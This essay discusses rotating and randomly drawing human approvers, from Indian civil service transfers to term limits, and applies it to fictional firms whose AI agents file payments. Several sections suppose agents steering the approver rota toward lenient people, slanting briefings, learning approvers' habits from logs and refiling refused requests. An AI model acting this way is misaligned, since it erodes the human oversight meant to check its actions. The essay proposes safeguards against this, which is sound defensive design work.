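In *T.S.R. Subramanian & Ors. Versus Union of India & Ors*, a case brought by retired civil servants and decided on 31 October 2013, the Supreme Court of India tried to limit these transfers. It ordered governments to set minimum terms and create boards of senior officials to advise on transfers, all within three months. Politicians could overrule a board, but only if they recorded their reasons. The court also told officials to put spoken instructions on file, so that nobody could later deny having given them.

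State governments objected that the boards would interfere with elected ministers and make officials answerable to two authorities. The court partly accommodated them by refusing to order independent boards with outside members unless parliament passed a law.

That concession left a weakness that an official body, the Hota Committee, had described nine years earlier. The committee found that some states already had boards of senior officials, but that these had mostly "merely formalized the wishes of their Chief Ministers". It wanted a summary inquiry before any early transfer, though the officer's own superior would ordinarily conduct it. It also wanted a three-member ombudsman who could award the officer damages and whose reports would go to the legislature, but the court's order did not include one.

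A minister told the Parliament of India that rule amendments of 28 January 2014 set a two-year minimum term for the main posts in the administrative, police and forest services and created the civil services boards. According to another answer in parliament, an earlier two-year rule had covered only 13 state groups of administrative officers. The statistics ministry also set up a board, whose members included a senior official chosen by the ministry's top civil servant (Ministry of Statistics & Programme Implementation's *Establishment of Civil Services Board and Fixation of Minimum Tenure* (2014)).

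Changing the rules did not always keep people in their posts. Ashok Khemka, an administrative officer in the state of Haryana, became its transport commissioner in late 2014 and clamped down on oversized lorries, whose owners went on strike. About four months after he started, the state moved him to the archaeology department and called the move routine. He retired in 2025 after more than 50 transfers in 34 years. His case shows that a two-year minimum won't protect an approver if the person she annoys can still grant exceptions to it. But the case is famous because it is extreme, so it can't show how often states ignore the minimum.

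### Freezing transfers in Rajasthan

The police in Rajasthan tested a stricter rule in a trial where researchers randomly assigned 162 police stations to different reforms (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021, *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India*). The rule banned transfers for at least two years, except for documented misconduct. Senior officers hoped that staff would get to know their area and that politicians would lose a way to put pressure on them.

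The ban only partly worked. Over about 18 months, 21% of staff left the stations under the ban, compared with 32% in the control stations. Politicians and the police pressed for exceptions. Crime victims in stations that had only the ban were 14 to 28 percentage points more likely to be satisfied, depending on the method, and the public feared the police less. These gains mostly shrank or disappeared in stations that also had other reforms. The ban had no clear effect on whether the police would register a complaint from a researcher posing as a victim. J-PAL's *Police Performance and Public Perception in Rajasthan, India*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, reports no detectable impact.

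The same trial also tested a written rota. Station chiefs usually decided who did which duty, and constables complained of favouritism. The new rule required stations to rotate duties on a published schedule and give everyone but the chief a regular day off. When surveyors asked for the schedule, 91% of these stations could produce one. But their constables changed duties no faster than constables at other stations, and by the fifth visit they were getting no more days off than the others.

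The two reforms probably turned out differently because of who had to enforce them. Headquarters approved transfers, so it could refuse some of them. The duty rota depended on the station chiefs, who lost power if they followed it. A company that asks its head of purchasing to run a rota meant to limit him should expect the rota to exist on paper but have little effect. Somebody outside the department needs to compare the published rota with the log of who decided each request.

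The same trial also supports planting requests with known errors. After researchers posing as victims had visited a station five times, it registered close to three quarters of their complaints, up from about half at first. The researchers had promised not to report individual results to the officers' superiors, so the officers improved just from knowing that somebody might be checking.

### Postings as a reward in Pakistan

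In *Making Moves Matter*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019) used transfers openly as an incentive. In a two-year experiment with 525 property tax inspectors, they ranked inspectors by performance and let them choose their next posts in that order, best first. Tax revenue growth rose by 30–41%, so revenue that would otherwise have grown by 10% a year grew by 13–14%.

An inspector works harder under this scheme only if he might lose the post he wants. If nobody else wants his favourite district, he will get it even if he comes last in the ranking, but if twenty people want it, each has a strong reason to rank higher. Khan and colleagues used a model to predict which inspectors faced the strongest incentives, and those inspectors improved more.

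The experiment is a good argument for rewarding people with postings when their results are easy to measure and the ranking rule is fixed in advance. Neither condition is easy to meet for approvers. Ranking them by the number of requests they handle would reward haste, and ranking them by the number they refuse would reward needless refusals. The share of planted errors they catch is a better measure, but only if the departments that file requests can't find out which errors are planted.

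Someone must also have the power to remove a bad approver. Gulzar and Pasquale's *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development* found, using data from nearly half a million villages, that India's rural employment scheme worked better where officials answered to one politician than to several. A politician who gets all the credit for an official's work has more reason to supervise it. Dividing power over approvers among many managers could therefore leave nobody responsible for a careless approver.

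### Reassigning senior officials in the United States

The American Senior Executive Service consists of several thousand top managers below the president's appointees. Congress created it in 1978 partly so that agencies could move managers where they were needed. But an agency can't reassign a career executive against her will during the first 120 days after a new agency head arrives, with narrow exceptions. The agency must give her 15 days' notice, or 60 days' notice and written reasons if the job is outside her commuting area. If she refuses the move, the agency can dismiss her.

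On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum arguing that senior federal executives use the president's authority and must therefore answer to him. It told agencies to appoint new boards to oversee executive posts, with political appointees in the majority. Within days, the Justice Department reassigned a group of senior career lawyers, some of them to a new office dealing with cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. One of the reassigned lawyers, Corey Amundson, resigned. He had led the section that prosecutors had to consult before charging a member of Congress.

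The administration said it was putting staff behind its priorities, which an elected government needs to be able to do. Former officials objected that moving specialists in corruption and national security to immigration work wasted their knowledge and was meant to make them leave. The 120-day rule didn't apply because the period starts when a new agency head is appointed, and the department still had an acting head.

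In April 2025 the health department put several leaders of the National Institutes of Health on leave and offered them jobs in the Indian Health Service, which treats Native Americans, often in remote places. The department said the service needed good people. One of the leaders, Jeanne Marrazzo, who had led the infectious disease institute, filed a complaint in September alleging retaliation for her objections to the administration's policies on research and vaccines. The department fired her a few weeks later.

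In December 2025 the State Department told nearly 30 career ambassadors that their postings would end in January 2026, although ambassadors usually stay three or four years. The department called the recalls standard practice, because an ambassador personally represents the president. The diplomats' union said they were unexplained and political. The department's argument is stronger for ambassadors than it was for Amundson, since an ambassador's job is to carry out the president's policy, while Amundson's included checking whether a prosecution was justified.

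A right to have a move reviewed gives officials little protection if the person who orders the moves also controls the reviewer. A US official who thinks a move was retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the special counsel and one of the board's members. Courts briefly reinstated both, but from April to October the board had too few members to decide appeals. In February 2026 the administration also finalized a rule that lets it reclassify an estimated 50,000 officials who influence policy so that they can't appeal to the board if they are dismissed. The administration says poor performers are too hard to remove, while unions say the rule will bring back political patronage.

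### Rules for ending a turn early

Choosing an approver at random doesn't protect her if somebody can remove her afterwards. Suppose again that four of the wholesaler's six bookkeepers would miss a false invoice. A random draw gives a crooked head of purchasing a 67% chance of getting one of those four. If he can remove the first approver and have another drawn, his chance rises to 93%. With two removals, he is certain to get one of the four.

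The wholesaler can prevent most of this with a few rules.

- It fixes every end date before the first approver starts and publishes the calendar. Nobody can extend a turn either, because an extension can be a reward. Staggered terms are no problem, as long as the dates are fixed.
- It fixes what the approver will do next. Femi's pay and her old job should be waiting for her, so that nobody can use a bad posting as a threat.
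- Early removal needs a written reason from a fixed list, much as the advocate general in *Rowicz* wanted for taking cases from a judge, and the list should include misconduct. The person asking for the removal submits the evidence beforehand.
- Somebody else decides, and the approver can reply first. In a firm of thirty people, the outside auditor or a non-executive director could do this. Neither should owe the post to anyone whose requests the approver judges.
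- The replacement comes from the next name on the list that the original draw produced, and she also gets any request that was open when the removal was proposed.

If the company suspects an approver of fraud, it should suspend her on full pay at once, then review the suspension within a few days. If the reviewer finds no good reason for the suspension, the approver returns and sees every request approved in her absence.

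The reviewer should also report once a year how many early removals each manager requested and how many requests each approver had refused in the month before the removal. One removal after a refusal may be a coincidence, but three requested by the same manager would deserve an investigation.

These rules make it slower to remove an approver who is merely bad at the job. With three-month turns, the company can usually wait for the turn to end and leave her out of the next draw. That decision needs the same review as a removal, or managers will use it to remove people quietly. With terms of two years or more, waiting would leave a bad approver in place too long, so failing a set share of planted requests should also be a ground for removal.

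### When an AI system draws up the rota

The wholesaler's agents already draw up the shifts, so the owner might well let one schedule the approvers too. An agent doesn't sell posts or hold grudges, and it can rearrange the calendar in seconds when somebody is ill, but it can cause the same problem as a hostile manager without any bad intentions.

Suppose the company tells the scheduling agent to keep payments moving. Three approvers refuse 2%, 5% and 15% of otherwise similar requests. The agent notices that requests move faster when the first approver is on duty, so it gives her 60% of the hours, the second 30% and the third 10%. The overall refusal rate falls from 7.3% with equal hours to 4.2%. Nobody has overruled an approver, and every change to the rota has a sensible reason, such as a long queue.

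It is safer to give the agent no say in the rota than to hide the refusals from it, because it can still work out from the length of the queue which approvers are strict. The repeatable draw that the Internet Engineering Task Force uses to pick its nominating committee can also fill a year's calendar. A rota with three approvers and four turns a year fits on one page, so the company gains little by using AI to write it.

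The agent can still help with exceptions. If Ana reports that she is ill, it can notify the next person on the list, but it can't choose who that is or decide that Ana is too tired to work. Any other change should be treated as an ordinary request and approved by someone outside the pool. The agents that file payments shouldn't be able to send requests to the scheduler or edit the calendar or its change log.

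The auditor can test for steering by comparing each approver's hours with the published calendar and with her refusal rate. If strict approvers keep losing hours to lenient ones, the company has a problem even if each swap looks reasonable. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on approvers of AI actions, though any company that logs its approvals and rota could do it in an afternoon.

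## Who gains influence when approvers keep changing

Rotating approvers on a fixed schedule protects a strict approver from a hostile manager, but it eventually removes every approver, including the good ones. The people who prepare the files and the departments that want things approved usually stay. Rotation could therefore shift power to both groups without anybody planning it. The best place to test this is the American states, 21 of which adopted term limits for state legislators in the early 1990s.

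### Newcomers and the governor's budget

A state legislature acts as an approver when it accepts or changes the governor's proposed budget. In *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and concluded that term limits increased the influence of governors and state agencies and reduced that of majority party leaders and committee chairs. An earlier survey of nearly 3,000 legislators by Carey, Niemi and Powell had similar results.

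Surveys record impressions, so budgets are a useful check. In California, according to PPIC, a public policy institute, the legislature became less likely to alter the governor's budget, although limits did not radically change its daily work. Slides by the political scientist Thad Kousser for CSG Midwest (2025), an association of state governments, show how much two other legislatures changed what the governor had asked for:

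| Budget | Change before limits | Change after limits |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, health care | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Oregon, higher education | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Maine, health care | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| Maine, higher education | 22.8% | 4.8% |

Two of the four changes shrank by almost 80%, while the other two stayed level or grew. Four budgets are weak evidence, since recessions and changes of party also affect them. But together with the surveys and the Californian result, they make it likely that term limits helped governors.

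The shift of influence toward governors is a little odd, because most states limit governors' terms too. It probably happens because a new governor inherits a budget office and agencies full of career officials, while a new legislator has much less help. Some of the shift may also come from legislators who work less hard in their last term.

Researchers disagree about who else gained influence. Carey, Niemi and Powell thought legislative staff might have. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that staff, agencies and interest groups had not become stronger, arguing that newcomers ask officials tougher questions and that lobbyists lose old friends. In an early survey in five states, lobbyists largely agreed that interest groups had gained, but Kousser lists interest groups' influence among the things that stayed the same.

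The Citizens Research Council of Michigan found that term limits had weakened the legislature against the executive without ending cosy relationships with lobbyists. It mostly blamed how short the limits were. At the time, Michigan allowed six years in one chamber and eight in the other, the strictest limits of the 15 states that had them. In 2022 its voters replaced these with a combined limit of 12 years. Even six years is much longer than a three-month turn approving payments.

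When approvers keep changing, the party most likely to gain influence is the one that files the requests and has permanent experts. At the wholesaler, this is the purchasing department, whose experts are AI agents.

### A year in Afghanistan, six months in Vietnam

Most American officials and soldiers who worked on rebuilding Afghanistan left within a year. SIGAR (2018), the US inspector general for the reconstruction, called the resulting loss of knowledge the "annual lobotomy". SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024) reports that in 2013, new staff at the command that equipped the Afghan army requested $195.2 million for specialized trucks, unaware that the White House had already approved an identical request from their predecessors. The command bought the trucks even though the Afghan government did not need them.

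Officials who supervised contractors could take three to four months to learn a contract, or about a third of their stay. One contractor had three supervisors in a row with different ideas about reporting, so its monthly reports were three pages, 30 pages or more than 1,000 pages long, depending on the supervisor.

Afghan interpreters were among those who gained influence. Rory Stewart, a former British diplomat, told SIGAR that foreigners who seldom left their bases were "very much held prisoner" by their Afghan interpreters, some of whom had biases or ulterior motives. SIGAR doubts that longer tours alone would have solved this, since an official who spends three years inside an embassy still depends on whoever translates. Similarly, an approver who sees requests only through an agent's summary depends on that agent, however long she serves.

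Long service alone did not bring influence. NATO's headquarters in Kabul had a few civilian advisers who had been there for seven years or more, but newcomers in a hurry to show progress mostly ignored them, which they could not do with the interpreters they had to use.

Short tours also increased battle deaths in Vietnam, where the US Army moved officers out of combat command after no more than six months. *Army Unit Cohesion in Vietnam* (Kaplan, 1987) cites studies from 1965 and 1966 in which battalions with more experienced commanders suffered battle deaths in large firefights at two thirds the rate of other battalions. Commanders who stayed longer may have been better officers, so experience may not explain the whole gap. But *Forging the Sword* (Towell, 2004) reports that many company commanders said they had become competent only a month or two before they had to leave.

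Towell also gives reasons not to blame every failure on turnover. American units fought well for years in Vietnam even though soldiers constantly came and went. The one-year limit on tours probably helped soldiers cope, since psychiatric cases made up 6% of medical evacuations in 1968, compared with about 23% in the Second World War. RAND's *The Effect of Personnel Stability on Organizational Performance* (2008) found no strong link between stable battalion leadership and results in training exercises. But armies have drills and manuals to guide newcomers through routine work, and an approver with a one-page briefing has much less guidance.

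### The AI system as permanent staff

Suppose one of the wholesaler's agents writes a one-page briefing on every large payment and keeps the files. When Ana takes over from Femi and wants to know why a supplier's last invoice was late, she asks the agent. After two years of three-month turns, the agent has worked with eight approvers and seen every request.

An agent like this would have spotted the duplicate truck order immediately, which is a good reason to have one. But it also chooses which facts, past cases and alternatives to include, and a newcomer can't check those choices against her own memory. If the briefing agent runs on the same model as the agents that file payments, Ana depends on that model for the information she uses to review its payments.

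The agent can mislead her without bad intentions. A 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalize too broadly. In a payment briefing, the same fault might turn "the warehouse has confirmed two of the three pallets" into "the warehouse has confirmed delivery".

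Slanted help can also change decisions. In an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, published the same year, people played a mayor dividing spare money among public services and could discuss the budget with a chatbot. Some of the chatbots had a political slant, and people's budgets moved towards it even when it went against their own party. The participants were members of the public in a single sitting. An experienced bookkeeper judging an invoice might resist a slanted briefing better, or she might resist it less if it is her two-hundredth that month.

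### How much a new approver helps

Rotation should reduce an agent's influence if that influence depends on knowing the individual approver. For example, an agent might learn that Femi approves quickly whenever a briefing opens with the delivery note, and start putting the note first. That knowledge may be worthless once Ana replaces Femi.

Two experiments published in 2025 reached different results on how much such knowledge helps a model persuade someone. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, education, politics and a few other details, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those details it had no clear advantage. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that tailoring arguments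 to the person increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Training and instructing a model to persuade had a much larger effect, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The larger experiment is probably the better guide, so rotation may do little against an agent whose arguments work on nearly everyone. But neither experiment gave the AI two thousand past decisions by the same person, as an approval log would.

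Rotation could even help the agent gain influence. If the agent can read the log, it can compare each new approver with earlier ones and may learn what sways beginners in general.

A company can also delete the agent's notes on Femi and block its access to past approvers' decisions, whereas it can't make a human secretary forget her last boss. This removes most of what the agent has learned about Femi's habits without replacing her. The block matters more than the deletion, because an agent that can still read the log could rebuild its notes in seconds.

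### Approvers who no longer do the work

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that overseers keep their skill by doing the work, and that AI takes this practice away. A lawyer who has spent two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI may become worse at noticing a missing clause.

There is some evidence that doctors lose skill after they start working with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the examinations that experienced doctors still did without the AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell within months, from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. Loss of skill is the most likely explanation, but the two groups of patients may have differed, and the AI was not assigned at random.

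Rotation can help or harm approvers' skills. If agents do all the bookkeeping, bookkeepers get no practice between turns as approvers, and each returns a little less able to spot a false invoice. The World Economic Forum's article suggests regular practice without AI, as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. Between turns, each bookkeeper could process a few dozen real invoices by hand every month, and the company could compare the results with the agents'.

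### Staff, second briefings and former approvers

Another remedy is to give approvers human staff who answer to them. At the wholesaler, one part-time assistant could fetch the original invoice and delivery note and phone suppliers to check bank details. The approvers, not the head of purchasing, should choose her and decide whether she stays. She could gain too much influence over the approvers, as Bagg fears the staff of a citizens' legislature would over its members. Her term should therefore be limited too, and should end in the middle of an approver's turn so that the two never leave together.

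A cheaper option is a second briefing from an agent built on another company's model. This agent would work from the original records without seeing the first briefing, and would list the reasons to refuse. When the two briefings disagree about a fact, the approver checks the document herself. This works only if neither agent can alter the records, and it won't catch a false invoice that looks genuine.

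The wholesaler can test the briefing's influence the same way as the handover notes', by withholding it from approvers for a random half of requests. If approvers refuse 2% of ordinary requests with the briefing and 5% without it, the company needs about 600 requests in each group, which together make up a whole year's invoices, for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Planted errors are much quicker, because if approvers catch half of them with the briefing and 90% without it, about 20 in each group are enough.

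Former approvers can pass on knowledge that a newcomer lacks. SIGAR recommends that everyone who leaves a post write a detailed memo for their successor and that agencies keep these memos in a searchable database. The briefing agent should not have access to the approvers' database, just as it should not have access to their handover notes.

What happened to NATO's advisers suggests that former approvers also need some formal say. The wholesaler could let one of them object in writing to any payment above $100,000 and require the current approver to answer in writing before she decides. But a supplier who captured Femi could then keep his influence after her turn ended, so the company should pick the adviser for each payment by lot from everyone who has served as approver.

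### Rotating the vote while everyone stays

According to VoxEU, the Federal Reserve's seven governors and the president of its New York bank vote at every meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates. The other 11 regional bank presidents share four votes, which rotate every year, but all of them attend and join the discussion, so a president who gets a vote in January has already been following the arguments.

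Presidents who attend without a vote seem to have little influence, though. *When Do FOMC Voting Rights Affect Monetary Policy?*, by Fos and Xu (2025), covers 472 FOMC meetings between 1969 and 2019. In 130 of them, inflation in the voting presidents' districts affected the interest rate, while inflation in the other presidents' districts had no significant effect. The rate therefore differed from what a vote of all the presidents would have produced. *Do the Voting Rights of Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Matter?*, by Xu, also reports that voting presidents dissent according to conditions in their own districts.

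Presidents don't seem to make up for not having a vote by talking more. Ehrmann, Tietz and Visser (2022), in *Voting Right Rotation, Behavior of Committee Members and Financial Market Reactions*, looked at what presidents said in meetings and public speeches. Their evidence fits better with the idea that having a vote makes presidents more involved.

The committee also has permanent staff, who prepare an economic forecast for each meeting. In the same 130 meetings, that forecast had no significant effect on the rate. This may be because each regional president has his own economists, much as an approver might have her own assistant and a second briefing. But Fos and Xu chose these meetings because local conditions mattered in them, so the staff's forecast may well have more effect in the others.

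A company such as the wholesaler could improve on the Federal Reserve's arrangement by having three approvers read and discuss each request, then picking one of them at random to approve or refuse it. All three would have to prepare, because any of them might have to decide. An approver who favours her old department would also decide only about a third of its requests, instead of all of them for a year.

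Having three people approve each decision takes three times as many hours, so it suits a few large decisions better than everyday invoices. It doesn't end long relationships, since a supplier can keep cultivating the same three people and the briefing agent can keep learning about them. Approvers still have to leave eventually, but a newcomer can learn the history from two colleagues who know the files instead of relying on the agent.

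## A worked rota for a company run largely by AI agents

The wholesaler has too few people for random selection to protect it much. A larger company, also imaginary, distributes building materials and has 600 employees and several thousand AI agents. Forty of the employees have passed a course that qualifies them to approve payments, software changes and dismissals. A crooked supplier controls four of the forty, and the company doesn't know which four. The company's agents file 300 requests a day that need a person's approval.

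I invented the inputs to the arithmetic below, but real figures on how people approve AI actions can replace some of these guesses.

### How often the supplier controls the decision

If one approver drawn at random decides a request, the chance that she is captured is 4 in 40, or 10%. There are 40 × 39 × 38 ÷ 6 = 9,880 possible panels of three. The product is divided by six because the same three people can be drawn in six orders.

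| Captured members | Counting | Panels | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 × 35 × 34 ÷ 6 | 7,140 | 72.3% |
| 1 | 4 × (36 × 35 ÷ 2) | 2,520 | 25.5% |
| 2 | (4 × 3 ÷ 2) × 36 | 216 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 4 × 3 × 2 ÷ 6 | 4 | 0.04% |

If a majority decides, the supplier controls 220 of the 9,880 possible panels, or 2.2%. It controls all three votes on 0.04% of panels. It would have to capture 20 of the 40 approvers to control half of all panels, but only two members to control a permanent committee of three.

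The panel's advantage over a single approver shrinks as more approvers are captured. If 12 of the 40 are captured, a single approver drawn at random is captured 30% of the time, and a panel has a captured majority 21% of the time. Both situations are plausible under the model of term lengths. With staggered terms of two and a half years, four to five approvers would be captured at any time at the model's lower rate of capture, and about 12 at the higher rate.

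### Honest approvers who miss a false request

The 2.2% figure assumes that honest approvers always spot a false request, but evidence from people working with AI agents suggests that they often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and saw one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic check. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so real users may be more careful.

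In other experiments, people judged requests better but still unevenly. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) approved between 40% and 67% of the prompts in which an agent overstepped its task, depending on how the permissions worked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested steps that are each allowed but together do something forbidden. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% with a chronological log, and 24% with a display built around the consequences, though the difference between the log and the display could be due to chance. The extra information also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

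Suppose the company's honest approvers do as well as the people who had the log, refusing 67.5% of false requests and 12.5% of good ones. If they judge independently and the four captured approvers always let the supplier's false requests through, the voting rule matters more than the size of the panel:

| Who decides | False requests stopped | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 61% | 13% |
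| Three, and two refusals stop a request | 66% | 4% |
| Three, and one refusal stops a request | 94% | 33% |

If the approvers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, a majority vote would stop 4% of false requests, compared with 12% for a single approver. Three people who read the same misleading summary will also tend to miss the same things, so the real gains are smaller than the table suggests.

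Refusing a third of all good requests would be unacceptable, but the company can treat a single refusal as a hold rather than a rejection. Someone outside the requesting department checks the approver's concern, for example by phoning the supplier. The three approvers then decide by majority vote. If the check always settles the facts, the supplier succeeds only when nobody objects or when two captured members outvote the third, so the panel still stops 93% of false requests.

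### Asking again until the answer changes

This protection weakens each time a refused request goes to a new approver or panel. After *n* fresh draws, the chance of having drawn at least one captured approver is 1 − 0.9ⁿ if one person decides, and the chance of having drawn at least one panel with a captured majority is 1 − (1 − 220/9,880)ⁿ if a panel decides.

| Fresh draws | Captured single approver | Captured majority of three |
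|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 11% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 36% |

An agent that isn't malicious can still file 20 requests in a minute. To limit repeated attempts, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, must go back to asking the user after its automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

A refused request should therefore return to the same three people. The U.S. Code has a similar rule for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), whose judges approve secret surveillance. A judge of that court may not hear an application that another of its judges has denied, unless the whole court sits together.

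The company also needs a way to correct a panel's mistakes. It could allow one appeal to nine approvers drawn from the 37 who have not seen the request. This would be safe because four captured approvers can't form a majority of nine. The requester should get the panel's reasons but not its members' names.

Even if requests are returned to the same panel, a supplier can send 20 different false invoices and get a separate draw for each. The company can stop all payments to a supplier after two refusals until the outside auditor has looked into the refusals. The supplier then gets two draws instead of 20, and its chance of meeting a captured majority is 4.4%.

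### Which requests need three people

If each member of a three-person panel spent ten minutes on a request, deciding 300 requests a day would take 150 hours, almost half the working time of all 40 approvers. Deciding 30 a day would take 15 hours, or about 22 minutes per approver.

AI companies already face this shortage of attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person.

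If panels spent three minutes on each request, they could get through all 300 in 45 hours, but they might catch very little. A study of more than 33,000 search warrants in Utah, summarised by UConn (2026), found that judges also took a median of three minutes per review, and dealt with one warrant in ten within a minute. They approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% in the end. A high approval rate may partly mean that the police file good applications, and members of the state's judiciary have questioned the study's conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio (2026).

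It is better to send fewer requests to panels. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Fixed rules then block the dangerous ones and allow the harmless ones, and only the rest go to a person. Few actions may be irreversible. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were, including trivial ones such as emailing a customer, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the company's research, *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*.

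A rough calculation shows which payments justify a panel of three. If an approver's time costs $60 an hour, three approvers cost $20 more per request than one. Holds take perhaps another half-hour of somebody's time on a third of the requests, which adds an average of $10 per request. For this extra $30, the company stops 93% of false requests instead of 61%. A panel is therefore worth its cost when the size of the payment multiplied by the chance that it is false exceeds about $94. That means payments above roughly $94,000 if one request in 1,000 is false, or above $9,400 if one in 100 is.

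Suppose this leaves 30 requests a day for panels, including every dismissal and every change to the payment software. An automatic check can screen the other 270, and one approver can read a random 30 of them the next day, which takes five hours. Each approver then spends about half an hour a day on approvals.

Automatic checks have done well on the kind of danger they were built for. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the commands that its testers mostly let through. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a similar check at Cursor, a programming tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that only about 7% of conversations interrupt the user. Both companies were measuring their own products. A forged invoice also looks much more innocent than a command to delete a database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live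 systems.

Many businesses have also become more cautious. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of organizations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% let agents make some changes to live systems based on automatic tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July.

Panels should judge whole transactions rather than single steps. Users of Claude Code refuse 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. To question a $60,000 payment, a panel needs to see the order, the delivery note, the price and the earlier payments to the same supplier, not just "send $60,000". Of the 290 reports of file problems in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that showed a command without explaining what it would do.

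### Why nobody should know today's panel

Suppose the company drew one panel for each working day and published the roster a quarter in advance. Over 65 days, there is a 77% chance that at least one panel would have a captured majority. The supplier could hold its invoice until that panel's day. Sending refused requests back to the same panel wouldn't help, because the supplier would submit only to the captured panel and never be refused.

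If the draw takes place only after the system has locked the request, the chance stays at 2.2% whatever the day. This is possible because the workload is light enough for all 40 approvers to be on call every day. The company can still publish who is in the pool and when each term ends.

Holidays are a smaller weakness in the rota. If only 12 approvers are at work and all four captured ones are among them, the chance that captured approvers form a majority of a panel is 24%. With 30 at work, it is 3.9%. Non-urgent requests should therefore wait until at least 30 approvers are available.

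### The rules on one page

1. The pool has 40 members. An outside examiner marks the qualifying course, and a lot fills the seats if too many people pass. The company publishes the list every quarter, where its agents can't edit it.
2. Members serve one term of two and a half years, which was a safe choice in the model of term lengths. Four leave each quarter. They may return after a year away, and they may not work for a supplier during that year.
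3. Panels decide dismissals, changes to payment software, changes to the approval system itself, and payments above the threshold. The system adds up payments to the same recipient over a month.
4. The system locks each request, then draws three members from different teams. They have one working day, and the requester never learns their names.
5. Each member records a vote before seeing the others'. One refusal holds the request for a check, and then two votes decide.
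6. A refused or withdrawn request goes back to the same panel, with one appeal to nine members. Two refusals freeze payments to the supplier.
7. Members register their interests, and the draw leaves out anyone with a conflict. The outside auditor rules on other objections, and an employee facing dismissal may strike one name without a reason.
8. A departing member gets no new requests in her last week, so she has none to hand over. She leaves her warnings and the facts behind them in notes that agents can't read. If one of her refused requests comes back, the next name from the original draw takes her seat.
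9. Only the auditor can remove a member early, for a reason on a published list and after hearing her side. Her old job and pay are waiting for her.

The rule about different teams can give more protection than the odds suggest, because the supplier's four friends can never form a majority on a panel if they all work in the same team.

### Signs that the rules are failing

No single refusal rate is healthy, because it depends on what people are reviewing:

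| Request | Reviewer | Refused or sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Single commands in Claude Code | Users | 3% |
| Plans in Claude Code | Users | 39% |
| Actions that Cursor's fixed rules don't settle | Automatic check | About 4% |
| Search warrants in Utah, first attempt | Judges | About 7% |
| Agents' code changes | Programmers | 11% in their earliest reviews, 6% in their latest |

Changes over time and differences between approvers are more useful. The auditor should look for these signs:

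- One supplier's requests pass far more often with some approvers than with others. A supplier with 30 panel requests a year meets each approver only about twice, so the test for rigged pairings needs several years of records to say much about one person. Approvals that break the company's written standard are a quicker clue.

- An approver refuses less and less. Among the reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed, 52% became more approving and 28% less.

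- Approvers spend less time reading. The time between filing and decision is a poor measure of this, because in the same study it rose from a median of 3.9 hours to 13.5 while comments became rarer. The system should record how long each request is open on the approver's screen. Large gaps between approvers are also worth a look, as Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, noted about Utah's judges.

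- Requests cluster on certain days or are often withdrawn. Timing shouldn't help anyone if the draw comes after the lock, so a cluster suggests that the names are leaking.

- Payments bunch just below the threshold. Small payments are always more common than large ones, so the company should compare the pattern with the one from before the threshold existed.

- Standing exemptions multiply. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through without a prompt. At the company, the equivalent would be a growing list of suppliers whose invoices skip the panel.

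- Approvers leave early. With four planned departures a quarter, two or three more soon after refusals of the same department's requests would justify an inquiry.

### When a fixed committee of experts is better

A drawn panel whose members are moderately good at spotting the supplier's false requests stops about 93% of them. A permanent committee that caught every false request unless captured would do better if its chance of capture was below about 7%. It is hard to guarantee so low a chance for three people whose names every supplier knows, and a captured committee lets every false request through until someone notices.

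Experts are still the better choice when few people can understand the decision, for example if only four of the company's engineers know its payment software. They are also better for rare decisions such as buying a competitor, which take months of study and get plenty of scrutiny from owners, banks and lawyers. Bribing a committee is less useful when outsiders can see what it decided and why.

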